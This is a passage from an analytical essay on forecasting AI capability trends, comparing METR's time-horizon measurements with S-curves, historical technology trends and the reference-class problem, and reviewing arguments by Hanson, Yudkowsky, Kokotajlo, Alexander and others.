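METR's measurements soon passed the ceiling of the simple S-curve, and one published in December 2025 was already above it. That measurement was for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 289 minutes, then at 320 minutes with the larger set of tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second estimate, 170 to 729 minutes, still included the implied ceiling.

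The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was much clearer. METR added the model on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the Wharton preprint. After a correction in March, its estimated horizon was 12 hours. METR (2026) then checked how much this estimate depended on choices in the analysis. Excluding publicly available tasks, which an AI might have seen in training, lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, still about twice the implied ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, was already at the limit of what the test could measure.

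The later models did not show growth slowing down either. In January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. By October the estimate was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR estimates each horizon, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

These results rule out a ceiling of three or four hours, but not S-curves in general. At a doubling time of 129 days, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 14 months. Someone who still expects a plateau can therefore fit a new, reasonable-looking curve after each surprise.

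The model with separate base and reasoning abilities is harder to judge. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. By spring 2026, the best models were above both curves. METR's test stopped being able to measure the best models just before the predicted plateau, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the plateau occurred.

### S-curves that multiply

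Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies whose effects multiply. They consider the product of k logistic curves, f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time and α, the gap between inflection points, is at least 2. The product grows in three stages.

1. Before the earliest inflection point, every curve is growing by a factor of about e, or 2.7, per unit of time. The product therefore grows by a factor of about e^k.
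2. Once j of the curves have flattened, only k − j are still growing, and the product grows by a factor of about e^(k − j).
3. After the last inflection point, there is nothing left to drive growth. The product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

With three technologies, growth starts at about 20-fold per unit of time, falls to about 7-fold, then to 2.7-fold, and then stops. Growth can therefore remain fast long after some of the technologies behind it have stopped improving. But on a logarithmic chart the line bends downwards each time one stops, whereas METR's line has become steeper, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four.

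The mismatch arises because the theorem treats every technology as if it had been growing from the start. The "1 +" in the fitted model's formula avoids this by giving reasoning no effect until somebody invents it. New inventions can then keep growth going at a steady rate. If a breakthrough arrives every two years, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten, the horizon will double about every seven months on average. If breakthroughs stop, the latest one can raise the horizon at most tenfold before it levels off.

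Ayres's envelope curve relied on the same assumption, that successor technologies would keep coming. Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting more breakthroughs, which nothing guarantees. Modis would put the burden of proof on those who expect the trend to bend. When marketing managers asked what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. They always said many times, and he replied that the trend already included such launches.

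That reply works well for products that appear every few months, but breakthroughs as large as reasoning are much rarer. If reasoning is the only one in the seven years of METR's data, the 95 percent confidence interval for their long-run frequency runs from one every 15 months to one every 280 years. That range is too wide to show whether the next one will arrive in time. People who follow the research may be able to say more, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to them.

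### Counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also combined several S-curves, but added them instead of multiplying them. They fitted three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves had midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers on a preprint server also had a midpoint near the end of 2024.

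The combined curve fits the data almost perfectly, and much more closely than an exponential does, but it has ten adjustable numbers for 60 data points. Its good fit to the two earlier waves also doesn't help find the ceiling of the third wave, which makes up about 95 percent of the projected total. The data stop in 2023, just before the fitted midpoint, so they cover less than the half of the curve that Debecker and Modis required.

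Some of the results for individual fields look wrong. The fitted midpoint for language research is early 2022, which would mean that the number of new papers per year peaked before ChatGPT came out that November. But ChatGPT set off a huge expansion of research on language models.

The number of systems also doesn't measure what they can do. The count could level off because a few companies come to dominate the field, even as their models continue to improve. Similarly, counting new types of aircraft would reveal little about how fast they flew. The forecast is therefore compatible with METR's results and provides almost no evidence about whether the time horizon will stop growing.

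### Bends forecast too early

Forecasters have also predicted bends that failed to arrive year after year. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples, solar power and birth rates.

According to Astral Codex Ten, successive editions of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that the amount of solar capacity added each year would level off or fall slightly, but actual installations kept growing. If the same amount is added every year, total capacity grows in a straight line. A logistic curve grows that way only around its inflection point, so each edition in effect placed the inflection point in the present.

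The agency describes these projections as scenarios that show where a given set of policies would lead, not as forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any one edition, but less so of a long run of errors in the same direction. Total electricity demand does set a ceiling for solar power, but in 2015 solar panels supplied only about 1 percent of the world's electricity. At 1 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is practically an exponential, and solar output could double more than five times before reaching half of the total.

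The United Nations made a similar mistake with countries where birth rates were falling. It repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but the decline continued at the same pace. It may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it was still going on in Colombia and Chile. The UN had some evidence for its projections, because fertility in several other countries had fallen to a low level and then partly recovered. The decline also has to slow at some point, because a birth rate can't fall below zero. But that limit allows decades of further decline and can't be used to predict when the slowdown will come.

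In both cases, forecasters reasonably believed that growth or decline must end, but wrongly took this as a reason to expect it to end soon. The cases don't show how common this mistake is, because Astral Codex Ten picked them as the worst examples it knew. Forecasters have also expected growth to last longer than it did, as with the logistic curve that put the ceiling for aircraft speed at orbital speed.

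### When the ceiling is known

A logistic forecast is much easier when the ceiling, K, is known from another source. The time left until the inflection point is then d · log₂((K − y)/y). For example, if 5 percent of households own a new appliance and the number doubles every year, ownership will reach half of all households in about 4.2 years (log₂(19)). This is one reason S-curves work fairly well for the spread of technologies, where the number of possible users sets the ceiling. They also suit epidemics, if doctors know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it.

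AI's time horizon has no such limit. METR adopted it partly because ordinary test scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to flatten even if AI keeps improving. A forecaster can easily predict that scores on a particular test will level off near 100 percent, but this reflects how the test is scored rather than a limit on AI.

The best-known success of this kind of forecasting is the 1956 prediction by M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, of when American oil production would peak. He used a bell-shaped curve for yearly production, which corresponds to an S-curve for the total ever produced. He took the S-curve's ceiling from estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, not from the shape of the production data. With a total of 150 billion barrels, production would peak around 1965, and with 200 billion it would peak around 1970. It peaked in 1970 and then fell for most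 of the next four decades.

Those estimates assumed the drilling methods of the time. Companies later learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 American production passed its 1970 level.

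## How should a forecaster choose the reference class?

Hubbert could take his ceiling from estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so forecasters compare its trend with older trends and must choose which ones. The choice matters even for a simple question, such as whether AI's trend will last five more years. METR's time horizon doubled about fifteen times between early 2019 and spring 2026. For the trend to last five more years, the time horizon would have to keep doubling at least every seven months until late 2031.

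We can describe the trend in AI as progress in computing, a series of test results, an expensive research programme or a technology that has improved quickly. All four descriptions are accurate, and each puts AI in a different reference class.

### One case, many classes

A forecaster could have classed the Messerschmitt that Fritz Wendel flew in April 1939 as a propeller aircraft or as an aircraft in general. Propeller aircraft had nearly reached their top speed, but jets were about to make aircraft much faster. No measurement of Wendel's plane could have shown which class to use.

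The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, which uses made-up figures, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so the two statistics lead to opposite advice about whether he should go there, even though both are correct.

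Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as frequency, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. But if nobody has collected those statistics, the rule doesn't determine which of the two wider classes to use. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases to learn from. The class that fits AI's trend perfectly contains only that trend, which hasn't ended yet.

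This may look like a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has a version of it:

- **Classical.** Probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so we have to decide which set of cases to count.
- **Logical.** Probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence we include.
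- **Propensity.** Probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so we have to say which features define the set-up.
- **Subjective.** Probability is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs will do, the theory gives a forecaster no guidance. If beliefs should match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

Hájek's answer is that all probabilities are conditional. On this view, AI's trend has one chance of lasting given that it is a trend in computing and another given that it is seven years old, but no single chance independent of such conditions. A forecaster no longer has to ask which probability is the true one, but still has to decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that doctors who treat a probability as their own degree of belief about a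 patient still need to decide which objective facts should determine it.

### Where the outside view works

The outside view works well for tasks that people repeat. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. One group planned where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

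The same method works for much larger projects. In 2002 the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28 percent. A planner can correct for this by adding the usual overrun to each new budget. The class still matters, because railways overran by 45 percent on average and roads by 20 percent. But the sample includes dozens of each, so a planner can use the right figure.

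The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasting methods in tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. Less than an hour of training, which included how to look for comparison classes and base rates, made their forecasts about 10% more accurate. The training covered other skills too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using base rates. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, which makes them much easier than a question about AI in 2031.

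### Five more years, by class

The table shows when AI's trend would end if it lasted as long as each of several older trends, with length measured first in years and then in doublings.

| Class | Period of progress | Doublings | End of AI's trend, matched on years | End of AI's trend, matched on doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston aircraft, record speed | 1903–1939 | 4 | 2055 | Already past |
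| All aircraft, record speed | 1903–1976 | 6 | 2092 | Already past |
| Human travel by any means, from early steam trains to Moon flights | 1829–1969 | 10 | 2159 | Already past |
| Processor clock speed | 1971–2004 | 12 | 2052 | Already past |
| Transistor density | 1971–today | 20 so far | After 2074 | After about 2028 |
| Technology trends in general | 20 years on average | Varies widely | 2039 | No single date |

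If we compare trends by how many years they lasted, every reference class gives an end date for the AI trend well after 2031. But AI has already gone through more doublings than any of the speed trends did. Five more years at seven months per doubling would bring it to about 24 doublings, which is more than transistor density has gone through in 55 years.

Whether to match trends by years or by doublings depends on what ends them. Wars, budgets and changes of fashion end trends after some number of years, however much the technology has improved, while physical limits end them after some number of doublings. But doubling a vehicle's speed, which takes eight times the power, isn't equivalent to doubling transistor density or AI's time horizon, so a limit on one is little evidence about the others.

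We also have to decide what counts as a lasting trend. The table counts a trend as lasting for as long as progress continued, even if it slowed. If we used a stricter test and required the pace to stay the same, transistor density would fail too, because it now takes longer to double than it did before 2020.

Each of the first five rows describes a single trend, so none of them gives a base rate. We can calculate one from the AI Impacts survey. By its dates, 19 periods of progress lasted more than seven years. Of these, 15 reached twelve years, two stopped before then, and the data for the other two ended too early to tell. Excluding the periods with incomplete data, 15 of 17, or 88 percent, lasted the extra five years.

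That figure assumes that AI's trend began in 2019. If we date it from AlexNet in 2012, the trend is 14 years old, and only 11 periods in the survey passed that age and have a known outcome. Eight of those, or 73 percent, lasted five more years. Under Lindy's rule, moving the start to 2012 raises the chance of five more years from 58 to 74 percent. The earlier date therefore lowers the estimate from the survey but raises the one from Lindy's rule.

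The next table shows how three other choices affect the answer.

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Record or typical aircraft speed, looking ahead from 1960 | The record rose by 36% in about five years | Airliner cruising speed rose by about 11% in three decades |
| Linear or logarithmic scale, comparing the air speed record in 1939–1955 with 1913–1939 | Progress sped up, from 13 to 22 mph a year | Progress slowed, from 5.3% to 3.5% a year |
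| Start of AI's trend, using Lindy's rule | From 2012: a 74% chance of five more years | From 2024: a 29% chance of five more years |

METR's trend follows the best models at each date, so it is more like a series of speed records than the speeds of ordinary airliners. A forecaster who wants to know how much work a typical company will hand over to AI should instead use the speeds of vehicles in regular service as the reference class.

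A forecaster with the facts right can put the chance that AI's trend lasts five more years at 29, 58, 73 or 88 percent, depending on the reference class. Someone who reasons from one famous trend can put it close to zero or close to 100 percent.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, have argued about reference classes since at least 2005. In an email discussion that year, Yudkowsky argued that an outside view requires past cases nearly as similar as repeated draws from the same distribution, and that there are none for AI. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many had come true.

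Yudkowsky objected that anyone who makes up a reference class after forming the question will be biased by the answer they expect. He asked why the class shouldn't be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook because the class was obvious. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple linear formulas often beat human intuition, although the world isn't linear. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning against treating important decisions as unique.

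In 2008 Hanson offered an outside view of his own. He listed four events after which growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He used the time between these events, and how much growth sped up after each, to estimate that another was likely within a century. He also estimated that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would then double every week to month.

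Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *The Weak Inside View* that the right forecasting method depends on what we know about the causes. Engineers who know exactly how each part behaves can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket without data from earlier flights. For familiar tasks with unpredictable delays, past results are a better guide than a plan. He thought that both methods fail when the causes themselves change, and that a forecaster can then draw only loose conclusions from the new causes, such as that progress should speed up.

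In 2008, Yudkowsky wouldn't have bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had done, because the law depends on how fast human engineers think. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) works through an extreme case in which human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months and then start running on those computers themselves.

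1. The first doubling takes 18 months.
2. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months.
3. The third takes four and a half months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before.
4. The total is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + …, which never exceeds 36 months, so speed would become infinite within three years.

Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure, because computers would reach physical limits first, but he trusted its direction. He compared the argument to Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. For years, low unemployment had gone along with high inflation. When the American central bank tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecaster needs to model the causes that would stay the same after a policy change.

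Hanson's best argument is that we can count transistors, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing chips or the "knowledge" of engineers, and other unmeasured quantities would give completely different forecasts. He wanted people to test new concepts on familiar problems before using them on unfamiliar ones. He has kept to this view, and *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes him advising people who discuss AI risk to "vet your abstractions more". When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his own series broke, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

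Yudkowsky wondered whether plain extrapolation or arguments about changing causes had done better when the two conflicted, and found it hard to think of a historical case. Aircraft and chips each provide one. Lundberg's argument from costs and time saved did better than the trend in aircraft speeds, but the chip trend did better than Moore's doubts about optical printing in the 1980s. Two cases are too few to show which method is more reliable.

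### Reference class tennis

By 2010, people who disagreed about AI were each claiming the outside view. On the forum LessWrong, one writer grouped the idea of self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson compared it to farming and industry. Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect small changes end up looking foolish. He observed that whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

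*Inside Outside View* gives a similar example. One person forecasts the effects of the internet by comparing it to agriculture, and another by comparing it to earlier advances in communication such as television. If both insist that they are taking the outside view, they have nothing more to say to each other.

*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats a choice between several plausible comparisons as a sign that none of them is reliable. In its imaginary dialogue, Plato argues that death must lead back to life, because sleep leads back to waking. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. People who argue about causes instead can at least look for evidence that would show one of them to be wrong.

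But Plato replies, with good reason, that if we allow arguments about which class is right, every software manager will claim that their project belongs to the class that finishes on time. Hanson shared this worry, and it is why the outside view needs some strictness to be useful. Hanson also denied that he had tried to end the debate by choosing a class. He wrote that he had continued to engage with Yudkowsky's arguments, and that the important question was how well grounded each side's concepts were.

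Their disagreement matters less for AI over the next five years than over the next fifty. As long as people direct most of the research, extending AI's trend resembles extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, which neither of them found unreasonable. If AI takes over the research during those five years, one of the trend's causes will have changed, so older trends will be a weaker guide. Yudkowsky's argument would then suggest faster progress, not a plateau.

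### Kokotajlo's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a summary of Tetlock's research and urged people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he recommended dropping the term. Someone had told him that since nobody has ever seen AI take off, forecasters must rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the method works best when there are many past cases.

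He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, what people meant by "outside view". Besides reference classes, the meanings included extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the good evidence from shopping, essays and forecasting tournaments supports reference classes, but that people were using the term to make their other methods look equally well tested.

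He didn't object to any of these methods, but he wanted people to say which one they were using. By his definitions, the survey's 88 percent is a reference-class forecast, although the class is small and uneven. The rows for aircraft and clock speed are analogies, and Lindy's rule supplies a prior, an estimate made before looking at any specific evidence. Of these three kinds of method, Kahneman, Flyvbjerg and Tetlock tested only the first.

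One reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo had gone too far, since people also misuse words such as "truth" but keep using them. The reviewer suggested asking what a person means instead. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter still found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Both versions of the advice stop people from borrowing credibility, but neither helps a forecaster who really is using a reference class choose the right one.

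### Choosing the class in advance

A forecaster can choose the reference class before seeing what forecast it gives, so that the forecast doesn't influence the choice. Medical researchers do something similar when they publish their analysis plan before collecting data. For AI, the forecaster would write down the class, the start date, the measure of performance and the definition of a plateau before looking up what happened to the older trends. This would have prevented anyone from trying both 2012 and 2019 as start dates and reporting the more convenient figure.

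Choosing a reference class in advance works less well for famous cases. Everyone who writes about AI already knows that airliners stopped getting faster and that chips kept improving, so choosing either of them "in advance" means little. A colleague could hide the names and show the forecaster only the first seven years of each series, but that requires a large collection of series assembled for another purpose. Even a class chosen blindly can be irrelevant, such as predictions by people whose names end in N.

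### Matching on causes

Yudkowsky's arguments suggest choosing past trends with similar causes rather than similar curves. If AI progress depends on rapidly growing spending by a few rich companies, it belongs with other trends that depended on a few large funders, such as particle accelerator energies and aircraft speed records.

This gives better reasons for a comparison, but it leaves very few cases. Suppose we find five close matches, and four of them lasted five more years. The base rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 percent. If we accept looser matches and find that 32 out of 40 lasted, the base rate is still 80 percent, but the interval narrows to 64 to 91 percent. The wider class gives a more precise estimate based on less relevant cases, which is Reichenbach's problem again.

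Insurers can use thousands of cases to find out which facts about drivers predict accidents. The survey has only 23 periods of progress, too few to find out statistically which features predict how long a trend lasts, so a forecaster has to decide from theory which causes matter. Hanson would ask how well anyone has tested that theory. And once we know enough about the causes to choose comparable cases well, we may learn more by studying the causes of AI's progress directly than by comparing it with past trends.

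### Averaging over classes

*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 LessWrong post, discusses what to do when a question has several outside views, as most do. An obvious response is to average them. If their errors are partly independent, some will cancel, and no single bad choice can ruin the forecast.

The average depends on which estimates we include. Averaging the survey's 88 percent with the 58 percent from Lindy's rule gives 73 percent. Adding the 29 percent that Lindy's rule gives for a trend that began in 2024 lowers the average to 58 percent, although we have learned nothing new about AI. Including both piston aircraft and all aircraft would count much of the same history twice. The estimates may also err in the same direction, since most collections of old trends leave out technologies that failed early.

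Ideally, we would give more weight to classes that have predicted AI's progress better so far. But all five named trends in the first table lasted more than seven years, so judged by duration, AI's first seven years fit them equally well. Forecasters usually choose the weights by intuition instead. Kokotajlo objects that Tetlock never recommended mixing inside and outside views this way, and that the tournaments didn't show that it works.

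### Reporting the range

The forecaster can also publish the answers for several reasonable choices and show which choice matters most. For AI's next five years, Lindy's rule gives anything from 29 to 74 percent, depending on the start date. If the trend began in 2019, the choice between the survey and Lindy's rule matters almost as much as the start date. A reader can then see that two people who disagree may have used different dates, and can ask them to defend those dates.

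A range doesn't settle which answer is best, and anyone can widen it by adding a far-fetched class, so the forecaster still has to judge which choices are reasonable. For AI, 2019 is easier to defend than 2024 as the start of the trend, because a recent change of pace doesn't make a trend new. That leaves a range of 58 to 88 percent before considering anything specific to AI. The survey's bias towards long-lived technologies is a reason to avoid the top of that range.

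A range of 58 to 88 percent is precise enough for some decisions. A government that would prepare for much more capable AI at a 58 percent chance would also prepare at 88 percent. But an investor who thinks a data centre is worth building only if the chance is above 75 percent can't decide from this range, and would have to look at what is driving AI's progress.

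## How are these histories used in arguments about AI?

Most people who use the history of older technologies to argue about AI pick one example and conclude that AI will follow the same path. Few give a range of probabilities. Some claim only that AI progress will eventually slow, while others claim that it will slow before AI reaches a particular level, such as human ability. The second claim needs much more evidence, but people on both sides often treat the two as the same.

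### Computing as the next aviation

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a detailed version of the comparison with aircraft in *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers. He imagines showing a Boeing engineer from 1965 what air travel would look like in 2014. The engineer had seen airliners go from about 105 mph in the 1920s to about 600 mph in the 1950s, and would have expected Moon bases and routine supersonic flights. Instead he would have found the Boeing 787, which looks much like the 707 and flies slightly slower.

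1. Aircraft stopped getting faster because each gain cost more than the last, supersonic flight had side effects such as sonic booms, and existing airliners were good enough for most passengers.
2. By 2014 computing was in a similar position. Heat had stopped clock speeds from rising, putting everything online had social costs, and phones were good enough for taking pictures and browsing.
3. Computing will therefore level off too, and the internet of 2060 will look recognisably like that of 2014.

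The first step of Cegłowski's argument agrees with the history of airliners, except that it exaggerates the damage to the ozone layer. He was also right about clock speeds. His argument is weakest where it relies on computers being "good enough", because that depends on what people use them for. He thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. Within ten years, AI companies were ordering fast processors more quickly than Nvidia could supply them, for a new use that needs enormous amounts of arithmetic. Airline passengers never found a similar reason to want Mach 3.

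Cegłowski considered AI and dismissed it. He said that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons, and that serious researchers would describe progress as slow and linear. But he was judging AI by how well it could copy a brain. Two years earlier, AlexNet had won an image-recognition contest by learning from labelled pictures, without simulating a brain. His forecast for the web may still come true, but it is not much use for forecasting AI.

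### If every trend flattens

Theodore Modis, who fitted thousands of logistic curves, argues more generally that anything growing under competition, including technology, eventually meets a limit and so follows an S-curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his long dispute with Ray Kurzweil, who took Moore's law as a model for technology in general. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he believes that successors keep replacing it and that the S-curves together grow exponentially, much like Ayres's envelope curve. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one larger S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

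If Kurzweil is right about that, the S-curve isn't in dispute, and Modis has to show that he can predict when it will bend. In 2005 he fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure today at about 92 percent. Modis called the forecast notional, but it should have been easier than forecasting AI, because internet use can't exceed 100 percent and AI has no such known ceiling.

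The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also cited processors and aircraft speeds as trends that continued until they stopped. For processors, this is true of clock speed but not of the number of transistors. Their main argument doesn't depend on either example. *AI scaling myths* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is about *scaling laws*, the regular way in which language models get better at predicting the next word as developers add computing power and data. Users care about new abilities, such as writing working software, and no law connects these to better prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. An essay in Fortune (2025) adds that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are only observations and might not hold forever. This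 is a rather weak warning, because Moore's law held for decades after people first predicted its end.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a scaling law can't guarantee new abilities, but new abilities kept appearing. In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's *Is AI progress slowing down?* discussed news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. By then METR's time horizon was growing faster than before, partly because OpenAI had begun training models to reason step by step. Scaling alone may well have been nearing its limit, as propellers were in 1939, but a new method took over.

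### Slowing down and slowing down in time

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, argues against people who answer every AI forecast by saying that all exponentials become S-curves. He agrees that they do, citing the airspeed record as a trend that flattened, and expects something similar to happen to AI at some point.

1. Every exponential trend flattens eventually, but this doesn't tell us when.
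2. Forecasters have often expected a trend to bend long before it did.
3. Anyone who says that AI will flatten before some worrying level therefore needs a model of what drives its progress, or else a default estimate for trends that nobody understands.
4. The usual default, Lindy's rule, gives AI's trend a good chance of lasting several more years.
5. So the fact that trends flatten is no reason to dismiss the worry.

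This works well against the slogan but less well as a defence of any particular forecast, because anyone who predicts that AI will reach a given level by a certain date also needs a model or a default. Alexander puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, but his own default gives only even odds that the trend lasts another seven years.

The essay also contains two factual slips. Alexander says the airspeed record stopped rising when ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph). The SR-71 that set the record had turbojets, though they worked partly like ramjets at top speed, and true ramjets had already flown much faster on the uncrewed X-7. This makes the other cause he mentions, a lack of economic and political will, more important than he suggests. He also dates GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, to 2017, but OpenAI released it in June 2018. That doesn't affect his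 estimate, which starts from 2019.

The history of engines is more relevant to Alexander's follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which responds to some critics who think that AGI will need a new kind of AI and must therefore be far away. He argues that new methods have let progress continue when old ones were yielding less, and estimates a 25 percent chance of another advance as big as the language model within three years. Jets kept aircraft getting faster after propellers, but when turbojets reached their limit, nobody would pay to use the rockets and ramjets that already existed. A new method keeps a trend going only if someone funds it, and funding has not so far been a problem for AI.

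We can calculate how much later AI would reach a given level if progress slowed. Suppose a measure of AI follows a logistic curve with ceiling K and initial doubling time d, and we want to know when it will reach level L.

1. Let E be the value that the measure would have had if the early exponential growth had continued. The logistic value is then y = E / (1 + E/K).
2. Setting y equal to L and solving for E gives E = L / (1 − L/K). This is how far the exponential would have got by the time the logistic curve reaches L.
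3. The exponential itself reached the level earlier, when E was equal to L.
4. Growing from L to L / (1 − L/K) takes the exponential d · log₂(1 / (1 − L/K)), and this is the delay.

The table gives the delay for an initial doubling time of four months.

| Ceiling compared with the level | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Half as high | AI never reaches the level |
| 10% higher | 14 months |
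| Twice as high | 4 months |
| 10 times as high | 18 days |
| 100 times as high | 2 days |

On a logistic curve, the slowdown hardly affects progress to a given level unless the ceiling is below that level or only a little above it. So even if AI's growth must slow, we can infer almost nothing from that about whether AI will reach the level unless we also know roughly where the ceiling is.

Transistor density, by contrast, is still rising, but each doubling takes longer than it used to. If AI's doubling time stretched from four months to a year, a level ten doublings away would take ten years to reach instead of a little over three. A gradual slowdown like this could delay AI progress a great deal even if there were no ceiling.

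### Where a plateau would lie

Critics of language models often claim that there is a limit to how far the models can improve. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini, an AI researcher, compares this argument to saying that you can get closer to the moon by building taller towers, but only so far. Carlini replies that nobody has found a clear limit for language models, and recommends wide margins of error because progress might continue or break down.

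The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, whose author has a PhD in computational neuroscience, predicts that AI will flatten at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". One reason it gives is that Moore's law is slowing. It quotes a former Intel chief executive, who said in 2015 that a doubling was taking closer to two and a half years than two, and cites forecasts that the law would end by around 2025. The number of transistors per chip has kept growing since then, though costs no longer fall as they used to. The limits of silicon are also unrelated to how much people know, so they can't explain why AI would flatten at that level.

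The author's argument about knowledge is better. Language models learn from what people have written, and learning more than that usually takes experiments, which even a very clever AI can't speed up much. AI became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, which worked because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. Nobody can simulate the whole world that accurately.

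This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine, say, than in Go, but not to expect a plateau at human level in every field. A mathematician can check a proof without an experiment, and Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that human mathematicians had failed to solve. The author's margin of error is also wide enough to include an AI with ten times as much knowledge as humanity, which few people would describe as stopping at the human level.

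One commenter on the post agreed that AI would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and a brain has to be small enough for birth, but computers have neither limit. The author admitted that the brain's power use, about 12 watts, suggests that AI could still become far more efficient. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander expects AI to level off eventually but sees no good argument for putting that point just below human level, or anywhere else in particular.

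Vehicle and chip speeds both levelled off far above their natural equivalents. The airspeed record passed the top speed of the fastest human sprinters, about 28 mph, soon after official records began in 1906, and stopped at nearly 80 times that speed. Processor clock speeds stopped rising steadily at 3.8 gigahertz, 38 million times the fastest rate the commenter gives for neurons. If AI followed the same pattern as aircraft, it could improve beyond human ability for decades before reaching an equally flat plateau.

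Machines don't always overtake nature, however. Engineers have worked on batteries for more than two centuries, but a lithium-ion battery still stores only about a thirtieth as much energy per kilogram as body fat. Even if AI progress plateaus, we can't infer from aircraft and batteries whether it would do so above or below human ability.

### Can we plot intelligence on a chart?

The best-known case for extending the trend is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

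1. Developers were using about half an order of magnitude more computing power each year, and better algorithms were worth about another half.
2. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, growth of this kind had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
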